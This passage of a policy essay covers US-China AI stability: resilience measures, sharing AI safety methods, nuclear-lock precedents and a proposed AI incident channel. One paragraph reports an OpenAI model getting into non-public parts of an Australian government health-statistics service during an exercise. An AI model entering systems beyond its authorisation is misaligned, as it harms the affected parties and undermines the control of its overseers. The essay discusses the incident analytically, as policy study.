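Quieter submarines, decoys and protected command networks help a state's forces survive an attack but don't shield its cities, so each side can still deter the other. Survivability can also replace a larger arsenal. If a state has 100 launchers and 5 per cent would survive a first strike, it can expect to have five left. Raising the survival rate to 20 per cent would leave it with 20, as would building 300 more launchers at the original rate. The rival would much prefer the higher survival rate, because a force of 400 launchers would be four times as dangerous if it struck first.

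The measure works best if both sides adopt it, which would require a change in American thinking. Planners who want to limit damage in a nuclear war would like Chinese missiles to be easy to find. To accept that China will have a secure deterrent, they would have to give up that hope, which the United States may have little chance of realising anyway. Each side would need to show that its weapons would survive an attack, but not where they are.

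#### Remote data centres

The remote sites that Hendrycks and colleagues favour would stay within a rival's reach, which would reassure the rival. But Mueller mentions the opposite tactic of putting likely targets near civilians so that an attack seems more likely to escalate. A rival may have fewer moral qualms about attacking a remote site.

Suppose a strike on a data centre in a city would kill 10,000 people, and a strike on a remote one would kill 100. Counting only these deaths, the remote site is better unless it makes a strike more than 100 times as likely. But if any strike also had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that killed ten million people, that risk would add 100,000 expected deaths per strike. Remote siting would then increase expected deaths if it made a strike more than about 10 per cent more likely. If it also halved the risk of escalation, because the victim had fewer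 deaths to avenge, the chance of a strike could double and remote siting would still reduce expected deaths.

Nobody knows which effect is larger. There is a good moral case for remote sites, because using civilians as a shield is hard to defend, but these sites are less clearly stabilising than MAIM's supporters suggest. Without a risk of attack, a company would choose a remote site only for cheap land and power.

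#### Security against terrorists and criminals

Defences against terrorists should not alarm either superpower, because they don't weaken either one's deterrent. The exception is fixing security flaws in software, which also shuts out foreign spies.

The United States and China have worked together on a similar problem. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes joint projects between Stanford University and Chinese agencies from 2014 to 2020, including work on security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. The projects built on much older relationships between scientists. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, recalls that China came late to nuclear science and safety and was "eager to learn".

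The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Official cooperation has since broken down because of their rivalry, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that helped bring experts from both countries to the centre in July 2026. Even cooperation against a shared threat can therefore break down over other disputes, which is a good reason to prefer measures that work without the other country's cooperation.

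Better ways of identifying attackers would help against both terrorists and states. Mueller calls them "unequivocally desirable", since a state that knows who attacked it can punish the right party and is less likely to blame a rival for a criminal's attack. This is slightly too generous, because although sensors in a country's own networks threaten nobody, the best evidence may come from spying inside a rival's networks, which the rival could easily mistake for preparation for an attack.

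### What America told the Soviets about nuclear locks

In the early 1960s, American officials worried that someone might use nuclear weapons based in Europe without the president's permission. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes a crash programme, drawn up by President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to fit those weapons with permissive action links. These are locks that stop anyone without the right code from arming a weapon.

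The United States also shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* recounts. Both countries stood to gain, because an unauthorised launch by either could have started a nuclear war. The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons.

The locks pass the test well. They didn't make Soviet missiles more accurate or American ones less effective, and the United States had reason to use them whatever Moscow did. But designers later encrypted information the weapon needs to detonate, and added devices that disable it if someone tampers with it. Describing these later locks would reveal more about the weapon, because they are so closely tied to it. A state that wants to share a safety method may therefore find it easiest to do so early, while the method is still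 simple.

Locks on weapons make it less risky to spread the weapons among more bases and keep them ready to fire, so their owner may do more of both. AI safety methods could have a similar unwanted side effect, since an army is more likely to deploy an AI that it trusts.

### Which AI safety methods a rival could have

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that it may again be in America's interest to keep a competitor safer. It warns that technical help could also improve China's AI, and that discussing risk management and incident reporting may be safer. This is more cautious than the precedent of the nuclear locks, which were a technical design. The caution is reasonable because many AI safety methods change the model itself, whereas a lock is separate from the explosive it guards.

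The 2025 study that recounts the history of the locks identifies four risks of joint safety research. The research may advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other technologies, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw. These risks differ greatly between methods.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one of the hardest safety techniques to share safely, because it makes models more useful as well as safer. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities are also hard to share safely. Safety testers need them to find out how dangerous a model could be, but anyone can use them to get better results. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks. Even a test for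 dangerous abilities can help a developer who wants to build them, by showing which changes bring the model closer to having them.

Sharing protocols is much safer, because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, when a risk is unacceptable, and what a developer should do next. They could also set a common standard for protecting model weights while each kept its own security arrangements secret, as countries already do with cryptography. CNAS (2025) recommends exchanging good practice on responding to AI incidents, even with adversaries. But a rule that developers must monitor their AI does little good if a developer doesn't know how, and states sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies.

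Some technical work also looks suitable for joint work between countries. Researchers can test the systems that monitor an AI without improving the AI itself. They can also develop ways to check how much computing power a training run used, which reveals nothing about how to train a better model. One country might hide a flaw in a joint design that would let it cheat later, but the partners could reduce this risk by publishing the design and paying outsiders to look for flaws. A shared computing centre is riskier because its users could train almost anything.

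A leader that considers sharing a method has to compare two effects. Let D be the harm it would suffer if the rival lost control of its AI, s the amount by which the method reduces the chance of that, m the number of months by which it speeds up the rival, and c the value to the leader of each month of its lead. Sharing pays if

sD > mc.

If D, the loss from a disaster, is 500 and the method cuts the chance of disaster from 10 to 6 per cent, the benefit is worth 20. If each month of lead is worth 5, the leader should share the method as long as it speeds up the rival by less than four months. Sharing is less worthwhile if the rival responds to the extra safety by taking more risks. Officials who dismiss loss of control as science fiction see little point in sharing because they set D close to zero.

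Some sharing happens without any government decision. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner for Americans working on AI safety. Restricting this work could make later cooperation harder. RAND notes that earlier contact between experts was important to cooperation on the nuclear locks, and argues that future cooperation on AI may depend on engagement now.

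### The measures compared

The table shows how each measure affects the four approaches, and whether it passes the test.

| Measure | Protection | Accepted vulnerability | Technology sharing | Offensive capability | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Backup power and communications** | Helps against attacks and accidents | Weakens non-nuclear retaliation | General methods are safe to share | Adds no weapons, but an attacker can endure more | Mostly |
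| **Broad pandemic defences** | Help against any source of disease | Little conflict | Easy to share | Little effect | Yes |
| **Survivable nuclear forces** | Protect weapons, not cities | Keep both sides exposed | Locations must stay secret | Preserve retaliation without a larger arsenal | Yes |
| **Remote data centres** | Protect people, not the site | Keep the site within reach | Little effect | May make a rival readier to strike | Uncertain |
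| **Security against terrorists and criminals** | Helps against theft and misuse | Software repairs may also keep out states | Standards are safe to share | Little effect | Mostly |
| **Identifying attackers** | Helps the victim respond correctly | Little conflict | States can share evidence, but not always its source | Makes threats of punishment more credible | Yes, unless it relies on intrusive spying |
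| **Separable AI safety methods** | Reduce accidents on both sides | Little conflict | Suitable to share early | Little effect, unless armies deploy more AI | Yes |
| **Hardened or concealed data centres** | Help against sabotage | Remove the exposure that MAIM needs | Make openness harder | Let the owner pursue dominance more safely | No |

### Can resilience encourage an attack?

The strongest objection to resilience is that a country able to withstand retaliation is less deterred from attacking. Bomb shelters are a familiar example, since a state that builds them may be planning to start a war and survive the retaliation. Mazarr's plan is vulnerable to this objection because he wants attackers to fear many kinds of retaliation, but the resilience he recommends would make several of them less painful.

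Resilience can make a state harder to deter by reducing the harm it would suffer from retaliation. Suppose a state would gain 50 from an attack but lose 80 when the victim retaliated against its power grid and economy, so it is deterred. If good backups prevented half of that loss, the state would lose only 40 and gain more than it lost. Nuclear retaliation would still deter it because the harm is so much greater. If the state would lose 10,000 and resilience prevented 30 per cent of that, the remaining 7,000 would still far exceed any plausible gain.

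The objection therefore applies mainly to backups, cybersecurity and disaster recovery, and to conflicts below the nuclear level. It applies even more strongly to hardened data centres, whose owner can ignore threats of sabotage. It barely applies to shared safety methods, or to pandemic defences, since neither country plans to retaliate with disease. A related worry is that a government whose survivable nuclear forces make it feel safe from invasion may take more risks in a conventional war.

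Much of the danger arises when only one side is resilient. If the victim in the example had equally good backups, an attack on its infrastructure might gain the attacker only 25, which is less than the 40 it would lose. This is another reason to share methods of resilience with a rival, even though each country would benefit from adopting them alone. But backups don't reduce every gain from an attack. If the attacker wanted territory that was still worth 50 to it, losing 40 to retaliation would not be enough to deter it.

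A country can also limit this risk by choosing what to make resilient. If it protects hospitals, water and emergency services but continues to depend on foreign trade, it can save many lives in a disaster and still have a great deal to lose from starting a war.

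## Talks, warning channels and agreed limits

A country resilient enough to survive an AI accident could still start a war over it if its leaders mistook the accident for an attack. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that holds health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia is a close American ally, so its officials had little reason to suspect Washington. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, officials there would have found a powerful American AI in their systems with no obvious explanation. A quick message from Washington could have explained the intrusion without reducing American military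 capability.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose China finds an American AI in the network that runs its power grid, and officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that this is an attack rather than an accident. They expect the United States to send a prompt explanation after 80 per cent of real accidents and a false one after 20 per cent of attacks. Receiving an explanation would lower their estimate to about 10 per cent, while receiving none would raise it to about 63 per cent.

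A channel therefore makes silence more alarming, and some silence is unavoidable because companies usually learn of accidents before governments do. If Washington heard in time to explain only 40 per cent of accidents, and Beijing knew this, silence would raise the estimate only to 36 per cent. The danger is greater if Beijing expects Washington to explain 80 per cent and it explains only 40, because Chinese officials would then often mistake silence after an accident for a sign of an attack. A government that opens a channel needs its developers to report accidents quickly, and it shouldn't promise more than they can deliver.

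Explanations are also less useful if an attacker can easily fake them. In the example, if attackers sent false explanations as often as innocent governments sent true ones, China would learn nothing from a message. A sender can make its explanation more believable by including details that the other side can check, such as when the model got in and which accounts it used, and by offering to help remove the model.

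Advance notice can prevent alarm if it reaches the right people. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews. China gave the United States notice in September 2024 before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. Governments could give similar notice before they start building an underground data centre, or before a developer tests a model with strong hacking skills on computers connected to the internet.

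### What the two governments have agreed

When Presidents Biden and Xi pledged in November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, they did not say what human control means. A president who had ten minutes to decide and followed an AI system's recommendation because there was no time to question it would still formally be in control. The pledge is hard to verify, but each government has its own reasons to keep it. They could strengthen it by adding that neither would launch based on an AI system's analysis alone.

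The current talks began after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the two governments agreed to a new round of discussions on AI safety. Chow reported in July that they gave few details. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that affect national security. The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The dialogue was the first only in this format, since officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

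At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel, in slightly different words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as referring to "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", and promising another exchange "by November", while China's State Council referred to "AI incidents" and an exchange "in November". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The Chinese statement doesn't use it. The term is mostly branding, since Trump uses it for AI in general. Still, a channel for superintelligence incidents sounds narrower than one for AI incidents, and the governments would need to settle which they mean.

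In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the dialogue and channel have no means of enforcement or verification. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. This modest aim is also why both governments could agree so quickly.

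It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry declined to say when the meeting would be or whether senior officials would attend, and referred a reporter to the department responsible (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). According to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that work on a new round had begun, but he may have meant only preparations. A week later there was still no public date.

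Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, but China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. The same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. By early December, neither government appears to have said publicly whether the round had taken place.

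### Deciding what to report, and to whom

A warning channel is of little use until both sides agree on what to report through it. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists questions that the November round could take up. The two sides would have to decide what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would also need to agree on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and on what happens to a government that fails to report one. A Chinese source involved in the negotiations told the account that there had been no time for such specifics in September.

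The Australian incident shows why the definition is difficult. The model did no known harm, so a rule based on damage would exclude it. A rule covering any unauthorised entry into a foreign government's systems would include it, but might also oblige each government to report its own spying, which neither would agree to do. A workable rule might cover only AI systems acting without any government's instructions, though the affected country would have to rely on the other country's assurance that nobody had given any.

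EconoTimes reports that the two governments have not said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. So far, economic officials have led the AI talks, and China's commerce ministry expects follow-up work to go through the trade mechanism. But in a suspected cyberattack, military commanders and security agencies are the ones who need facts within minutes.

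Tying the AI talks to trade also exposes them to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If it lapsed and Beijing or Washington suspended the trade consultations in protest, the AI talks might stop too, just as relations were getting worse.

Regular use would make the channel more dependable. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article from the Institute for Security and Technology, that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Duty officers who exchange routine messages every week learn whom to call and how the other side words things. They can also rehearse a fictional incident to find where a message is delayed. The channel has to work during a crisis, so it shouldn't depend on a public network that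 a runaway AI or a cyberattack could disable. The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient communications system for preventing conflict.

### Lines that worked and lines that went unanswered

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two countries agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried text rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think. Operators tested it every hour.

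The hotline proved useful during the Six-Day War in June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. Soviet forces nearby might have thought the planes were joining the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. He gave up nothing by sending the message, and he could not have delivered it as quickly through an embassy.

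The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been following each other at close range, and several had collided. The agreement barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and set out signals for announcing manoeuvres. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints. Serious incidents became less common, though neither navy gave up any ships. But the rules could not stop deliberate collisions. In 1988 Soviet vessels bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow objected to their presence in waters it claimed.

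Military lines between the United States and China have a poorer record. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to him. In 2008 the two countries agreed to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries. China suspended several kinds of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Xi and Biden agreed to restore military contacts that November.

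| Arrangement | Who communicates | What it covers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963** | National leaders, in writing | Any crisis | Helped to explain military movements in 1967 |
| **Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972** | Naval officers | Dangerous manoeuvres | Fewer serious incidents, but no protection against deliberate ones |
| **US–China defence telephone link, 2008** | Defence officials | Military crises | China declined a call in 2023 |
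| **US–China AI incident channel, announced 2026** | Not announced | AI incidents, not yet defined | No publicly known use |

The calls went unanswered for political rather than technical reasons. American officials tend to think a crisis line matters most when relations are bad, whereas Chinese officials have often treated military contact as dependent on good relations. Beijing also has a reason to dislike lines that make close encounters safer, because most of these encounters happen near China's coast and the United States could repeat them more often if they were safer. This objection may apply less to AI incidents, since they could start in either country and neither gains from leaving them unexplained. Even so, Washington would be unwise to assume that Beijing will answer.

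The 1972 agreement is probably the better model for AI. It regulated conduct instead of numbers, and the people who dealt with the problem every day ran it. The United States and China could similarly agree to keep AI agents out of each other's nuclear command networks, hospitals and power grids. The comparison is limited because a captain could see whose ship was pointing guns at him, while the owner of a network may not know who sent the AI inside it. Developers could give their agents a digital mark that identifies them, much as a ship flies a flag. Spies would remove the mark, but an agent without one would at least look more suspicious than an agent that had entered by accident.

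### What happens just below a red line

Governments can also use talks to say which actions would provoke a response. A clear red line makes a threat more useful, but the rival also learns how much it can do without provoking a response.

Suppose a rival can break into a country's networks to any depth from 0 to 10 and gains one point for each level it reaches. The country announces that it will punish anything beyond level 6 with a penalty of 20 points. The rival stops at 6. If it knew only that the limit was between 3 and 9, with every level equally likely, it would do best to stop at 3, because each further level would add more expected punishment than gain.

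This result, which seems to favour vagueness, reverses if the punishment is mild. With a penalty of 5, a rival facing the clear line still stops at 6, because going to 10 would leave it with only 5. A rival facing the vague line would gain only 3 by playing safe, so it goes to 10 and accepts the penalty. Vague lines therefore suit threats that are severe and believable, such as nuclear retaliation. Most responses to AI incidents would be milder, which is a reason to draw clear lines.

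AI systems might also cross a line without orders. A government could promise to treat any promptly reported incident as an accident, but attackers would then have a reason to report their attacks as accidents. A safer promise would offer a milder response only if the other side also helped to remove the AI and repair the damage, because an attacker would then have to give up most of what it had gained.

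### Talking to learn or to gain time

Some people who favour talks, such as Jeannette Chu, the former diplomat whom Chow quotes, want them partly to gather intelligence. Chinese delegates can read such remarks too, and may disclose less as a result. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reports. This should be possible for a warning channel, since the recipient needs to know what a model did and how to stop it, not how the developer trained it.

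A country can also use talks to delay a rival. If it expected to reach superintelligence in one year, it would gain a great deal from two years of negotiations if they persuaded the rival to wait. Lonergan quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Each government can therefore suspect the other of continuing to race during talks. A rival can protect itself by continuing its own work until the talks produce a limit that it can check, but then development doesn't slow during the talks.

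A warning channel does not prevent a deliberate bid for dominance. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter protested over the hotline. The hotline worked, but Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, when Soviet forces had just killed the Afghan leader. A government that meant to use superintelligence to dominate its rivals would have good reason to answer their questions by describing the project as medical research.

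### Small concessions before trust

Two governments that still suspect each other can begin limiting a race through reciprocal concessions. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a version of this in 1962. One side announces a small concession, carries it out whether or not the other has promised anything, and invites a response. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. Throughout, the first side keeps enough strength to defend itself if the rival takes advantage.

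In the simple race game, mutual restraint is worth 4, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0, so a state does better by holding back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too. It could instead hold back on a tenth of what is at stake, and on the rest only if the rival responds in kind. If the rival does so and keeps to it, the state gets 4. If not, the state loses the first tenth and races for the rest, which gives it 1.8. At 60 per cent confidence, this approach averages 3.12, compared with 2.6 from racing throughout. It beats racing at any confidence above about 17 per cent.

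Much of this benefit depends on the rival's first response being honest. A patient rival might match the small concession to cheat on the large one, which would leave the state with 0.4. If the rival always did this when hostile, which has a 40 per cent chance, the average would fall to 2.56 and racing would be slightly better. Governments can guard against this by increasing the concessions gradually, so that a rival gains little by cheating on any single step.

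Nuclear history gives some reason to think that one state's restraint can encourage another's. On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The hotline agreement followed ten days later, and a treaty banning atmospheric tests followed that August, though negotiators had been working on both for some time. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar cuts within about a week. These cuts removed thousands of weapons from service much faster than a treaty could have. But they included no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises.

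The 1991 exchange is also encouraging because both governments were motivated by the same fear. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and they were afraid of losing track of its weapons. A shared fear of losing control of AI could motivate a similar exchange between Washington and Beijing, if leaders in both capitals take the risk seriously.

The first steps should be easy to take, easy for the other side to see and useful even if it does not respond. The United States could name a duty officer whom Beijing can reach at any hour and publish a list of incidents it would report. China could do the same, and then each could send the other an account of a past accident. Later steps might include notice of very large training runs. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng, similarly argues for starting with farm trade, because results are easier to get there than on AI or chips and can build trust for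 the harder subjects.

Unofficial contacts can help prepare these steps. In the podcast discussion *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years of private talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. Such experts can test an idea without committing their governments to it, and can keep meeting when officials stop.

The September proposal did not cover chip restrictions, Beijing's main grievance, and this limits what Washington can offer in return for larger concessions. Pace is a bigger difficulty, because under Osgood's method each side needs time to observe a response before deciding on the next step. If a round takes six months, ten rounds take five years, and a sudden jump in AI capabilities during that time could make the next concession far more dangerous than either government expected at the start.
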